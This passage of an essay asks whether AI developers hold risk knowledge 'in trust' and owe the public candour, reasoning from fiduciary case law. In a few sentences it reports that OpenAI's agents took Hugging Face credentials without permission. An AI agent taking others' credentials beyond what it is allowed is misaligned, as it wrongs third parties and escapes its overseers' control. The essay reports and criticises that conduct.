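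Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, apparently in part over safety concerns. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board gave in and reinstated him, and all but one of the directors who had stood by the dismissal left. Several safety-minded researchers later left too, and Fried and Reiter suspect OpenAI became less safe as a result. They think a kill switch like Anthropic's reduces this risk, but admit it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

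Their criticism applies to any developer that declares itself humanity's trustee. The developer's managers would decide what is good for humanity, and humanity could not replace them if they decided badly.

But two failures are weak evidence against guardians in general, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Ordinary trustees don't usually face replacement by their beneficiaries either. The law controls them mainly by requiring them to avoid conflicts of interest, inform themselves and account for what they do. Giving the power back to investors would do little to help the public, since investors have more reason than anyone to want a bad test result kept quiet.

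OpenAI's board may have failed partly because it lacked information. When it dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it had reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. The board depended on the company's managers for information, much as the public does. If the managers had owed the public candour, outsiders could have judged whether the board was right. Fried and Reiter's objection therefore applies more strongly to a company that asks people to trust its judgment of what is good for humanity than to one that tells them what it has found.

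## Can a fiduciary duty be owed to everyone, including future people?

A company that sincerely promises to put humanity first may still owe it no fiduciary duty, because humanity may be too large and too divided for anyone to be loyal to. Courts have faced this problem mostly in lawsuits against governments, which also have to serve everyone.

### The public as a beneficiary

Nursing home residents in Alberta can be required to pay for their housing and meals, but the province is responsible for their medical care. James Darwish, who managed his mother's affairs, learned from the local health authority that about two-thirds of her monthly housing charge was for a "care component". He concluded that residents were paying for care the province should have covered. He and a non-profit group sued on behalf of about 12,500 residents, more than half of them 85 or older. Among other claims, they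 argued that the province owed the residents a fiduciary duty.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011) ended that claim before trial, although the residents could go on trying to get their money back. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the court, followed Galambos v Perez in requiring more than vulnerability. Outside the established categories, claimants must also show:

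1. an undertaking by the alleged fiduciary to act in the beneficiaries' best interests;
2. a defined person or class of persons who are vulnerable to the fiduciary's control; and
3. a legal or substantial practical interest of theirs that the fiduciary's decisions could harm.

Alberta had a duty to provide medical care, but it had never undertaken to be loyal to nursing home residents when it set their charges. McLachlin added that a "general obligation to the public" does not count as an undertaking, and that "[n]o fiduciary duty is owed to the public as a whole".

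Both remarks come from a passage about governments. A government can rarely promise to put one group first because it has to divide limited resources among groups with equally good claims, which a company does not have to do. McLachlin also thought that a fiduciary must forsake the interests of all others in favour of the beneficiary. If OpenAI promises to put humanity before its investors, it forsakes the investors' interests in this way, whereas a government that promises to serve the public is only promising to do its job. Her remark about undertakings therefore applies less well to a developer that has made such a promise.

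Her demand for a defined class is harder to escape, because she applied it to private parties as well. She wrote that fiduciary duties "do not exist at large" but only in specific relationships between particular parties. A Canadian court would therefore probably reject the legal claim that developers are fiduciaries of the public. The moral claim could survive if a fiduciary can do without a defined class. There are four apparent difficulties:

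- A fiduciary has to know whom to serve.
- The members of a very large group want incompatible things.
- Many of the people whom AI could harm have not been born.
- Somebody has to be able to hold the fiduciary to account.

### Serving a purpose

An English court considered a similar problem in 1805. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*, Ann Cracherode left most of her estate to the bishop in trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, challenged the gift. The judge, Sir William Grant, held it invalid because if no court could control what the bishop did with the money, he would in effect own it. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes Grant's statement of the rule, known as the *beneficiary principle*: "[t]here must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance".

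A developer that claims to hold its risk knowledge for humanity's benefit is in a position rather like the bishop's. If its managers can use the knowledge however they like and nobody can object, holding it for humanity's benefit differs little from simply owning it.

But Grant made an exception for charities. If Cracherode had left her money for the relief of the poor, the gift would have been valid even though no particular poor person could claim a share. An ordinary trust must have identifiable beneficiaries, but a charitable trust fails if its founder meant it for specific people.

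In *Fiduciary Governance*, Miller and Gold (2015) build a general theory on this exception. They distinguish *service mandates*, under which a fiduciary acts for particular people, from *governance mandates*, under which she pursues an abstract purpose. A lawyer has a service mandate and cannot act as a lawyer without a client. The trustee of a fund for family literacy has a governance mandate. People who learn to read benefit from her work, but she owes loyalty to the purpose, and her job continues as the learners change.

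Miller and Gold use this distinction to criticize theories that treat judges or legislators as fiduciaries of "the people". For a judge, "the people" might mean the residents of her district, all citizens, foreigners affected by her rulings, or even future generations. An AI developer's beneficiaries would be just as uncertain. Miller and Gold suggest asking instead what purpose the office serves. A legislator can pursue environmental protection, for example, without first deciding whose interest in clean rivers takes priority.

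A developer could likewise treat protecting people from its models' dangers as its purpose. Miller and Gold require a purpose to be "tolerably clear", and this one is clearer than "the benefit of humanity", which resembles Cracherode's benevolence and liberality. The managers with the network test could see, without a list of threatened hospitals, that hiding the result to protect a launch date does not serve that purpose.

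A drawback of a governance mandate, however, is that the fiduciary doesn't owe its duties to anyone in particular. A patient whose hospital closes after a cyberattack could say that the developer broke its duty and that he suffered for it, but not that it betrayed him as its beneficiary. The theory also does not show that a developer *has* a mandate. In Miller and Gold's account, a fiduciary's powers come from someone else, such as the donor who sets up a charitable trust or the state that creates a public office. OpenAI's nonprofit fits this description fairly well, since donors gave it money for a stated purpose, but a developer that began as an ordinary business and built its models with its investors' money does not.

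### When beneficiaries disagree

Trustees often serve people whose interests conflict. Suppose a man leaves a fund to his widow for her lifetime and then to his daughter. Shares that pay high dividends but lose value would suit the widow, while shares that grow but pay nothing would suit the daughter. The trustee owes both women a *duty of impartiality* and must consider each fairly, without favouring one unless authorised to, but need not treat them identically. If the man's will said that his widow's comfort came first, the trustee would have to give it priority.

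Evan Fox-Decent, a legal theorist whom Miller and Gold quote, says that in such cases the duty of loyalty becomes one of "fairness and reasonableness". A lawyer acting for a tenant need not be fair to the landlord, but a trustee with two beneficiaries must be fair to both.

Impartiality also gives less guidance when nobody has written a will. Suppose a developer can release a medical research model now or spend a year making it harder to misuse. Releasing it now would save 1,000 lives among present users, because new treatments would reach them sooner. But copies of the model would stay in circulation, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that fifty years from now someone would use one to kill 4 million people, most of whom have not yet been born. The expected number of later deaths is 4,000, and a delay would remove this risk.

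The instruction to act for the beneficiaries does not settle the matter, since both groups are beneficiaries. The developer has to decide how much a death in fifty years counts compared with a death now. If *w* is that weight, the net benefit of an immediate release, measured in present lives, is

1,000 − 4,000*w*.

| Weighting | *w* | Net benefit of immediate release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
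| Later deaths count equally | 1 | 1,000 − 4,000 = −3,000 | Wait |
| Later deaths count 3% less for each year of delay | 1 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 0.228 | 1,000 − 912 = +88 | Release |

The answer changes when *w* is a quarter, or a discount of about 2.8% a year. Two equally honest trustees could therefore reach opposite decisions if one discounts the future at 2% and the other at 3%.

Equal weighting seems the better of the two for deaths. Economists discount future money partly because money invested today will grow, but a life saved today does not turn into several lives later. People in fifty years may have better defences against misuse, but that is a reason to think the disaster less likely than 1 in 1,000, not to care less about its victims. A defender of the present users could still object that the developer has made commitments to them but not to people who will live in fifty years. Others would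 reject the whole calculation because it lets gains to one group justify a risk to another that gets nothing in return.

Loyalty doesn't resolve this dispute, but it rules out some ways of resolving it. A company that picks a 3% discount *because* that figure permits a profitable release is disloyal, even if someone else could choose 3% in good faith. Outsiders could hardly tell which motive was at work from the decision alone. They could tell more easily if the company had fixed its weighting before it knew the test results, or if it published the estimates so that others could apply their own weighting.

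Such conflicts are worse for decisions about release than for most decisions about disclosure. Users, hospital patients and people born in 2060 are all likely to be safer if someone competent outside the company knows about the network test. But publishing it could help hospitals that can fix their software quickly while putting those that can't at greater risk.

### States as fiduciaries of humanity

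States must constantly act for people with conflicting interests, and some theorists think they do so as fiduciaries. In *Fiduciaries of humanity*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue that a state's authority arises from its responsibility to respect and protect its people's human rights. Restating their view in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) describe states as fiduciaries both of their own people and of humanity.

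Their example is refugees. International law divides the earth's land among states. If every state could turn an exile away, she would be trespassing wherever she went, and nobody could claim that the division had been made on her behalf. They conclude that states hold their territory on the condition that they help to protect such people. States would owe this duty to outsiders who could come from anywhere and to whom they have promised nothing, so it is a useful precedent for anyone who thinks developers have duties to people other than their customers.

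The theory also has a way to deal with conflicts. The "criterion of legitimacy" in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) requires that a state's action be interpretable as action in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to its power. Torture fails because nobody can present it as done on the victim's behalf. A law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets limits sellers' freedom of expression, but it passes because the state can justify it publicly, even to the sellers.

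This criterion would rule out the worst decisions, such as a developer hiding the network test for profit, but the medical research model is a harder case. A developer might be able to justify either choice to everyone affected, provided it had treated like cases alike and given due regard to their interests, because the criterion leaves open how to weigh those interests.

But a company probably cannot take a state's place in this theory, even if critics are wrong to deny that the theory fits international law. Fox-Decent and Criddle hold that no private party may dictate terms to another, even reasonably and in good faith, because the two are equals. In their view, public authority exists to solve this problem. A developer that decides by itself how much danger everyone else must accept seems to be dictating terms in this way, however conscientiously it decides. Their theory is therefore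 a better argument for giving the decision to a public body than for asking developers to make it as humanity's trustees.

### People who do not exist yet

Trust law allows beneficiaries who have not yet been born. A grandmother can leave money in trust for all her grandchildren, including those born after her death. Under the American rule that Miller and Gold quote, a beneficiary need not be identifiable when the trust begins, as long as the trustee can identify them within a time limit. The traditional limit is 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began, although many American states have relaxed or abolished it.

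Charitable trusts are exempt from the limit because they serve purposes. According to a textbook that Miller and Gold cite, the oldest in England established a school in Canterbury some 1,500 years ago. Its founders could not have known about today's pupils, but the trust's purpose still covers them. A developer's duty to protect people from its models could cover people in 2200 in the same way.

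Future people pose a deeper problem for any theory that requires a fiduciary to make particular people better off. A widely used AI model would change how people work, where they live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. If an early release leads to a disaster in fifty years, many of the younger victims would never have existed if the developer had waited. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the release made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

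The grandmother's trustee can mostly ignore this problem, because her investment decisions rarely affect which grandchildren are born, and she can ask what is best for whoever is born. A developer might avoid the problem by adopting a purpose, such as preventing disasters, that does not depend on which people would otherwise have existed. But this again gives up the idea that the developer owes loyalty to the victims themselves.

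A developer also cannot learn from a purpose what future people would accept. The widow and the daughter can both complain to the trustee, and a court can appoint someone to represent the daughter's unborn children. Nobody has the job of representing future people to a developer's managers, for example by objecting that a 3% discount rate is unfair to people born in 2060.

### Who could enforce it

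For charities, the attorney general is the "somebody" whom Grant required. ITPA calls this solution somewhat artificial, since the attorney general is not the person who benefits, but it allows a court to control the trustee. In the United States, fellow trustees and people with a special interest in the charity can usually sue too, and some states now let the donor sue.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already used their powers over charities to obtain safety terms from OpenAI. They do not have these powers over a developer that has never been a charity. They also answer to the voters of their own states, so neither a patient in Nairobi nor anyone born in 2060 has a say in whether they act. An attorney general who has never heard of the network test cannot object to its concealment, so an enforceable duty to the public would probably have to include a duty to report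 to whoever enforces it.

The *public trust doctrine*, which is strongest in American state law, is an attempt to let citizens enforce a trust themselves. Under it, governments hold certain natural resources in trust for the public. Illinois granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including much of Chicago's harbour, and repealed the grant four years later. The company wanted to keep the land, but in Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois (1892) the US Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that a legislature could not give up control of waters it held in trust for the people.

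Campaigners have tried to extend the doctrine to the atmosphere. In Juliana v. United States, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 over its support for fossil fuels. The climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for "future generations", so people who did not yet exist were nominally parties to the case. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that there was evidence of serious harm to the young people, but ruled two to one that they could not sue. They wanted a court to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and the majority thought such a plan was a matter for elected politicians. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

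Oregon's highest court reached a similar result on different grounds in Chernaik v. Brown (2020). It refused to extend the public trust doctrine beyond navigable waters and the land under them. It also refused to impose on the state the broad duties of a private trustee. The plaintiffs had hoped those duties would require the state to protect the waters from climate change.

The doctrine therefore works best when the trustee is a government, the resource is a definite thing such as a harbour, and a court can protect it with a simple order. A judge can forbid a legislature to give away a lakebed, but would find it much harder to supervise every decision about how much AI risk is acceptable. An order to hand over one test result would be closer to the lakebed case.

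### How strict a duty to everyone can be

Making the fiduciary loyal to a purpose is a good solution to the difficulty of naming beneficiaries, and it brings future people within the duty, but it leaves nobody in particular with a right to demand loyalty. The people the purpose is meant to help will still have conflicting interests. Impartiality and public justification can make the fiduciary's decisions fairer, but they replace single-minded loyalty with a balancing of interests on which honest people will disagree. Attorneys general can enforce the duty against developers that are charities, to the extent that they know what those developers are doing, but enforcement remains unsolved for most other developers.

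Of the fiduciary rules, the one against conflicts of interest is weakened least when a duty is owed to everyone. Miller and Gold think it applies in almost the same way to fiduciaries who serve a purpose as to those who serve particular persons, because anyone with discretion might exercise it with biased judgment, whatever the discretion is for. They concede that the standard of a beneficiary's best interests has no direct equivalent for purposes. A developer with a duty to everyone would thus have wide freedom to decide what protects people best, but it would have to keep its own profits out of the decision as strictly as any trustee.

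## Can knowledge be held in trust?

A trustee normally holds property, such as the house that A left to B in trust for C. B can't both hand over the house and keep it. But the managers with the network test could tell every hospital in the country about it and still know everything they knew before, so saying they hold the result "in trust" may be only a figure of speech. Judges have faced the same problem in disputes over business information, medical records and a patient's cells, and they have not agreed on the answer.

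### The solicitor who bought the shares

Thomas Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. In December 1956 he and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, represented the trust at the company's annual meeting. Boardman concluded that the only remedy was to buy control of the company. The House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), better known as *Boardman v Phipps*, records that one of the trustees would not consider buying more shares for the trust "under any circumstances". So Boardman and Phipps decided to buy shares with their own money.

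The negotiations took about two years. For part of that time Boardman said he was acting for the trust, and so obtained detailed accounts and learned about the company's factories and its property in Australia. The two men acquired almost all the shares the trust did not own. They sold the unprofitable parts of the business and paid out the money to shareholders, including the trust. Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate, then sued the two men for the same share of their profit. He won by three votes to two, although the trial judge had cleared Boardman of any intention to deceive and the trust had gained.

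According to Hicks's *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, the five judges disagreed about whether the information was property. Lord Hodson and Lord Guest considered it trust property, which meant that Boardman had in effect speculated with something that belonged to the trust. The other three denied that it was property in the ordinary sense. Lord Upjohn wrote that information is "normally open to all who have eyes to read and ears to hear" (quoted in *Phipps v Boardman*, a summary of the case). In his view, courts protect confidential information because of the relationship in which someone acquired it. Lord Cohen agreed that the information was not strictly property but still voted against Boardman, because Boardman had got both the information and the chance to buy while acting for the trustees. Cohen's vote decided the case, so Boardman lost without a majority holding that the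 information was trust property.

The court did find a trust in the case, but it was over the shares. The original order, which Hicks found, declared that the two men held five-eighteenths of their shares as *constructive trustees*, people whom a court treats as trustees because of how they acquired something. Hicks also describes an earlier case in which company directors had to give up the profit on shares they had bought through their position. Outsiders who had learned of the same opportunity from one of the directors were free to use it, so the information "belonged" to the company only as against its own directors. Someone who thinks a developer holds risk knowledge in trust could make a similarly modest claim, that the developer may not use the knowledge just as it likes. They would not have to show that the public owns it.

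### Two patients who wanted their files

Margaret MacDonald stopped taking thyroid pills that earlier doctors had prescribed after her doctor, Elizabeth McInerney, advised her to. She began to worry about her earlier care and asked McInerney for her complete file. McInerney sent her own notes but withheld other doctors' reports, which she believed were theirs to release.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), Justice La Forest held that the doctor owned the paper medical records, but that the patient, MacDonald, was entitled to inspect and copy the information in them. Information that a patient confides about herself remains "in a fundamental sense, one's own", he wrote, and the doctor holds it "in a fashion somewhat akin to a trust". He saw no need to call the information the patient's property, because the doctor's fiduciary duty protected her well enough. He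 also reasoned that a patient who cannot see her file may be unable to find out whether her doctor has been loyal, which is a reason for access that doesn't depend on whom the information is about.

The right covers only information the doctor obtained in providing treatment, and the doctor may refuse access if disclosure is likely to do substantial harm to the patient's health or to harm someone else. But the doctor has to prove this, since the patient can only guess what the file contains. One worry on McInerney's side was that doctors would write less if patients could read their notes. La Forest replied that doctors already have a duty to keep accurate records.

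Four years later, Julie Breen lost a similar case in the High Court of Australia, *Breen v Williams* (1996). She had received silicone breast implants, one of which had leaked, and she wanted her records to join a settlement with the American manufacturer. Dr Cholmondeley Williams, a surgeon who had treated her after the implant surgery, would release his records only if she gave up any claim against him. He later offered to write her a report on their contents. She refused both offers and claimed a right to the records themselves.

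Justices Dawson and Toohey said there is "no proprietorship in information as information", because once one person tells another something, it belongs equally to both. The beneficiary of a trust may see the trust's documents because she has an interest in the trust property, and a patient has no such interest. They also didn't think a doctor acts as his patient's representative, as an agent does. He must treat her with reasonable skill and care, and she can sue him if he doesn't. They thought the Canadian approach extended fiduciary duty "by assertion rather than analysis".

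Chief Justice Brennan nevertheless accepted that a doctor has a contractual duty to give a patient information if withholding it might damage her health, as long as her request is reasonable and she pays for the service. So under Australian law a patient could be entitled to information in her records without being entitled to see the records themselves. According to AustLII's *Access to medical records*, amendments to the federal Privacy Act have since overridden the doctor's right to refuse access.

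The Australian judges were right that calling information "somewhat akin to" trust property does not prove that anyone owes a duty. But La Forest's point about loyalty is hard to answer with an offer like Williams's, because a doctor's own report on his notes is of little use to a patient who wants to check up on him.

### Moore's cells

John Moore had leukaemia. In 1976 David Golde, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended that surgeons remove Moore's spleen. Moore later alleged that Golde had already arranged to use part of it for research without telling him. For nearly seven years Moore travelled from Seattle so that Golde could take samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented. He also acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that wanted to exploit the cell line. When Moore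 asked whether his tissue had any commercial value, he was allegedly told it had none.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed all this was true in order to decide whether Moore had a case. It held that Golde had a fiduciary duty to reveal his research and financial interests before asking for Moore's consent, because they might have affected Golde's medical judgment. But it rejected Moore's claim to own the cells and everything developed from them. The court reasoned that the patented cell line was distinct from the cells in Moore's body, and that the patent rewarded the researchers' inventive effort. It also worried that if Moore owned the cells, he could sue scientists who had used them without knowing anything was wrong. Requiring disclosure, in the court's view, would protect patients without deterring people from doing or funding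 research.

Golde had to disclose his own stake in the treatment, so Moore did not have to own anything to be entitled to that information. The university and the companies that hoped to profit from the cells were not Moore's doctors and owed him no fiduciary duty of their own.

### What the trust-like duties turn on

La Forest's comparison with a trust is most natural when the information is about the beneficiary, came from or through her, and was received by the holder in a role taken on for her. Not all of the cases have all of these features, and the developer's network test has even fewer.

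| Case | Is the information about the beneficiary? | Did it come from or through the beneficiary? | Did the holder have a role undertaken for the beneficiary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman | No, about a company in which the trust held shares | Yes, through the trust's shareholding | Yes | He gives up his profit |
| McInerney | Yes | Largely | Yes | The patient may see the records |
| Breen | Yes | Largely | Yes, but only to treat and advise her | No right to see the records |
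| Moore | No, about the doctor's own interests | No | Yes | The doctor must disclose his interests |
| Network test | No, about the model, though the danger is to the public | No | Disputed | No comparable decision |

Whether someone who holds information has a duty to others depends mostly on their role. Boardman and Golde both had duties even though the information was not about the people they served. Breen lost because the judges took a narrow view of what her doctor had undertaken to do for her.

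The network test is about the public only in the way that a storm forecast is about the town in its path. The forecast may be vital to the residents, but it contains nothing private that they told the forecaster. The result didn't come from the public either, except perhaps indirectly, because frontier models learn from text that millions of people wrote. The Californian judges would probably have found that connection too weak. They thought a patented cell line was too different from Moore's cells to be his, and a test result is even further removed from a blog post in the model's training data.

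As for the role, a developer that has promised to serve humanity can be said to have taken one on. The case is stronger for OpenAI's nonprofit because it had donors. On Cohen's reasoning, its staff could not have treated what they learned while working with donors' money as theirs to exploit. The case is weaker for a developer that began as an ordinary business, because the same reasoning suggests that its engineers hold what they learn at work for their employer, if for anyone.

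The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found in July 2026 were information about Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents had taken them without permission. OpenAI had not undertaken to act on Hugging Face's behalf, but it would be perverse if a company owed less to someone whose secrets its agents had stolen than a doctor owes to a patient who confides in him. OpenAI's duty to tell Hugging Face is very strong, but it is a duty to put right a wrong, and it gives the rest of the public no claim to the information.

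### Whose investment, whose danger?

The moral argument for a trust can start from what the knowledge is good for, rather than where it came from. The result of the network test might help a hospital prevent a break-in. It also shows the developer what needs fixing, and the developer can still fix it after warning the hospital. Sharing the result takes away only the advantage the developer gets from other people's ignorance. Such an advantage is sometimes fair, as when a racing team is rewarded for designing a good car by keeping the design secret. But a developer that hides a danger gets to sell its model to people who might object if they knew about the danger, and there is little reason to protect that advantage.

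Developers can reasonably answer that they paid for the model, the computing power and the staff who ran the test, while the hospital paid for none of it. The law lets companies keep *trade secrets*, which are valuable business information that they take care to keep confidential. One reason for this protection is that companies would spend less on discoveries if rivals could copy them at once. A full report of the network test might contain such secrets, for instance about how the company trained the model or got the best performance out of it. Here too, strict duties might discourage testing, much as the court in Moore's case feared that uncertainty over who owned cells would discourage investment.

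Trade secrecy is a weaker defence than it appears. In *Force India Formula One Team Ltd v 1 Malaysia Racing Team Sdn*, a 2012 dispute between racing teams, the English judge Richard Arnold said that confidential information "is not property", even though businesspeople often treat it as property. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* (2014) notes that other English courts have confirmed this. American courts have been readier to treat trade secrets as property. A developer cannot consistently argue that the public has no trust over the test result because information is not property, and also claim to own the result as it owns its offices.

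Trade secrecy mainly protects a company against people who take or leak its secrets. It does not determine whether the company owes someone a warning. Even a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secrets can give way to the safety of other people, as the Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged in MacDonald's case. It would be strange if a company's commercial secrets deserved more protection than a patient's secrets.

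So the developer's investment does not justify hiding the danger, but it is a good reason not to treat all of its risk knowledge as trust property. If all of it were, the developer would be in the position of Boardman, who had to give up his gain, apart from an allowance for his work, even though he had made the trust richer. Likewise, a developer that discovered a flaw, announced it, repaired it and sold more copies of the safer model would owe the public the extra profit, which would punish conduct the public should want.

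### Trusteeship without property

A narrower rule would forbid a developer to profit from *concealing* what it knows. Boardman could have kept his profit if the beneficiaries had agreed to the purchase with full knowledge of the facts. Suppose that announcing the network test would delay the launch and cost the company $200 million, and its managers keep quiet for that reason. The company gains $200 million from their silence, and it has no decent claim to that part of its profit. No member of the public has a five-eighteenths share of it, so in practice a government would have to collect it as a penalty. The rule is simpler to apply as a moral one, since it means that the managers may not count the $200 million as a reason for silence.

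The rule also lets people profit from protecting others against a danger, provided they disclose it. The ferry owner who warned walkers about the rotten bridge could keep the fares. Likewise, a developer could sell hospitals software that defends against what its model can do if it announced the danger, but not if it hid the danger and passed the software off as a routine upgrade.

The duty to account can also apply to knowledge. A trustee's accounts show what came in, what went out and why. A developer could keep a similar record of the tests it ran, what they showed, whom it told and what it changed as a result. This record would be useful even if nobody owned the results, and it would help outsiders judge the managers' reasons for any decision to stay silent.

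Access is harder to adapt, because La Forest assumed that the doctor already owed the patient loyalty and gave her access so that she could check that the doctor was loyal. Where a developer has taken on such a duty, his argument applies well. Only the developer has the evidence, so it should have to justify a refusal, and the exception for harm to others would let it withhold a working method of breaking into networks. A clear report would serve most people better than the logs. But someone has to be able to compare the report with the logs, or the public is left with the sort of offer that Williams made to Breen.

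Even a generous right of access would leave a gap, because it would help only those who know there is something to ask for. MacDonald had to ask for her records before McInerney was obliged to show them to her, and she could ask because she knew she had a file. The hospital does not know that there was a test, so it would not know to ask about it.

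## Must a developer volunteer what it finds without being asked?

The threatened hospital does not know what to ask for, so the developer would have to speak first. The law rarely requires this of strangers. Swinton, for example, could not recover from the bank that sold him a house without telling him it had termites. But the law often requires fiduciaries to disclose what they know without being asked.

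### The printer and the bank

In 1975 and 1976 a man named Chiarella worked in the composing room of a New York printing firm that handled announcements of corporate takeover bids. The bidders hid the companies' names until the night of the final printing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), he worked out the targets from other details in the documents. He bought shares in those companies without telling the sellers what he knew, and sold them as soon as the bids became public. In 14 months he made just over $30,000.

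A jury convicted Chiarella of securities fraud. The trial judge had told the jurors, in effect, that they could convict him for trading on important information that he knew others in the market lacked. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that silence is fraudulent only if a person has a duty to speak, and objected that the instruction gave Chiarella "a duty to everyone". Such a duty arises from a relationship of trust and confidence, and Chiarella was a complete stranger to the sellers. The Court also rejected the appeal court's view that he had a duty to speak because he regularly received secret information through his job.

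This weakens the case for deriving a legal duty of candour from exclusive knowledge alone. A frontier developer also regularly gets important information because of its position, and it is a stranger to most of the people its models could harm.

The ruling is less damaging to the moral claim. The court was interpreting a fraud statute in a criminal case, and it thought Congress should decide whether to create such a broad duty. Justice Stevens added that the court had not put a "stamp of approval" on what Chiarella did, since he may have wronged the bidders whose secrets he used. The stakes also differ, because the developer's silence leaves the hospital exposed to a danger it never chose, whereas the sellers in Chiarella's case lost a profit on shares they had chosen to sell.

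Chief Justice Burger, who dissented, explained that strangers may usually keep quiet so that people can profit from their skill and hard work in finding things out. He thought this rule should give way when someone gets the information unlawfully, so Chiarella should have either disclosed what he knew or not traded. His exception does not apply to the network test, which the developer ran on its own model. It fits the credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face much better.

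An earlier case that the court discussed, Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States (1972), shows how a relationship can create a duty to disclose. A group of Native Americans had formed a corporation to manage assets derived from tribal holdings, and a local bank recorded transfers of the corporation's shares. Two of the bank's assistant managers helped shareholders sell. They knew that buyers outside the group were paying more in a second market, but did not tell the shareholders. The bank's staff could have stayed silent if the bank had only recorded transfers, but it had also taken on a duty to act for the shareholders, who relied on its staff when they sold.

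The shareholders could reasonably take the managers' silence to mean that no better price was available. People expect a fiduciary, unlike a stranger, to speak up if something is wrong, so a fiduciary who stays silent about a problem misleads them much as a lie would. The developer's silence is therefore most clearly wrong if the developer has given people reason to expect a warning, for example by promising to put safety before profit. This explanation applies less well to the patient who has never heard of the company, since he draws no conclusion from its silence.

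### What trustees and doctors must volunteer

Under section 82 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of American trust law, a trustee must answer beneficiaries' questions and also keep them reasonably informed about significant developments in the trust, particularly material information they need to protect their interests. Suppose B holds a house in trust for C and learns that the city may build a motorway next to it. B must tell C even if she hasn't asked, because she might want to object to the plan or ask B to sell.

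The duty of candour lasts as long as the trust, and Lange makes the same point about AI assistants. He thinks the documents companies publish when they release a model satisfy part of the duty, but that companies do much less to tell users about later changes. A developer that publishes a thorough safety report in March and discovers a serious danger in June would not meet a trustee's standard by pointing to the report.

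Doctors must volunteer information too. In the D.C. Circuit case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Dr Spence, a neurosurgeon, recommended a spinal operation to Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe back pain. Canterbury did not ask what it involved. His mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches years later.

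Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of such operations, even without an accident like the fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could consider it, and the appeal court ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor must reasonably disclose the options and their dangers, because the choice belongs to the patient and the patient usually has nobody else to ask. According to Casebriefs' *Canterbury v. Spence*, a summary for law students, the doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person would consider "significant" when deciding.

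Two parts of the court's reasoning apply well to AI developers. Most American courts at the time required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit rejected this limit, partly because it would let doctors decide what to reveal. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse its silence about the network test by showing that its competitors also keep such results quiet. The court was also not persuaded by Spence's fear that patients would react badly. A company that withholds information about a danger because the public might panic is making the same argument with less excuse, since Spence was at least trying to get a patient treated.

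But Canterbury had to decide whether to have an operation, and his consent was worthless without the facts. Nobody asks the hospital to consent to a model's release, but its managers need the facts for other decisions, such as whether to spend money on backups. This supports a duty to warn people who could act on the warning, which is narrower than a duty to tell everyone everything.

The court called disclosure part of ordinary due care, but it also based the doctor's duty on the patient's trust and "well-nigh abject" dependence on the doctor for information. So someone who denies that developers are fiduciaries could still accept that careful developers must warn people.

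### Owning up

A developer has most reason to hide what it knows about its own mistakes. English law requires at least some fiduciaries to confess theirs. *Directorial Disclosure* (2005) describes Item Software v Fassihi (2004), in which a software company was renegotiating an important contract while its sales director, Fassihi, secretly approached the client to try to take the contract for himself. At the same time, he encouraged the company to press for better terms. Neither Fassihi nor the company got the contract.

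Fassihi's bad advice did not cause the loss, because the managing director would have taken a hard line anyway. But the trial judge found that if the managing director had known what Fassihi was doing, the shock would have made him accept the client's terms. Ho and Lee explain in *A Director's Duty to Confess* that the Court of Appeal therefore held Fassihi liable for keeping quiet about his own misconduct. Lady Justice Arden based this liability on a director's duty to act in what he in good faith considers the company's best interests, and Fassihi could not have believed that the company was better off not knowing.

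Ho and Lee regard the Fassihi ruling as a significant extension of the law. Before it, disclosure mainly served to excuse a fiduciary. A director who revealed a conflict of interest and got permission could keep his profit, but staying silent was not a separate wrong. Under a 1932 House of Lords decision, an ordinary employee has no general duty to confess wrongdoing. In 2006 an Australian judge refused to follow Fassihi, reasoning that fiduciary duties only forbid actions and never require them, but an English judge adopted Fassihi's reasoning the same year.

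Ho and Lee try to reconcile the ruling with older law by treating Fassihi's silence as a deliberate act against the company's interests. On their account, a director who doesn't think to mention something does not breach this duty. Managers at an AI developer who know that a safeguard failed and say nothing because the news would embarrass them would therefore resemble Fassihi. But if nobody connects two alerts that different teams have seen, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, the silence would not be disloyal, though the developer may have been careless.

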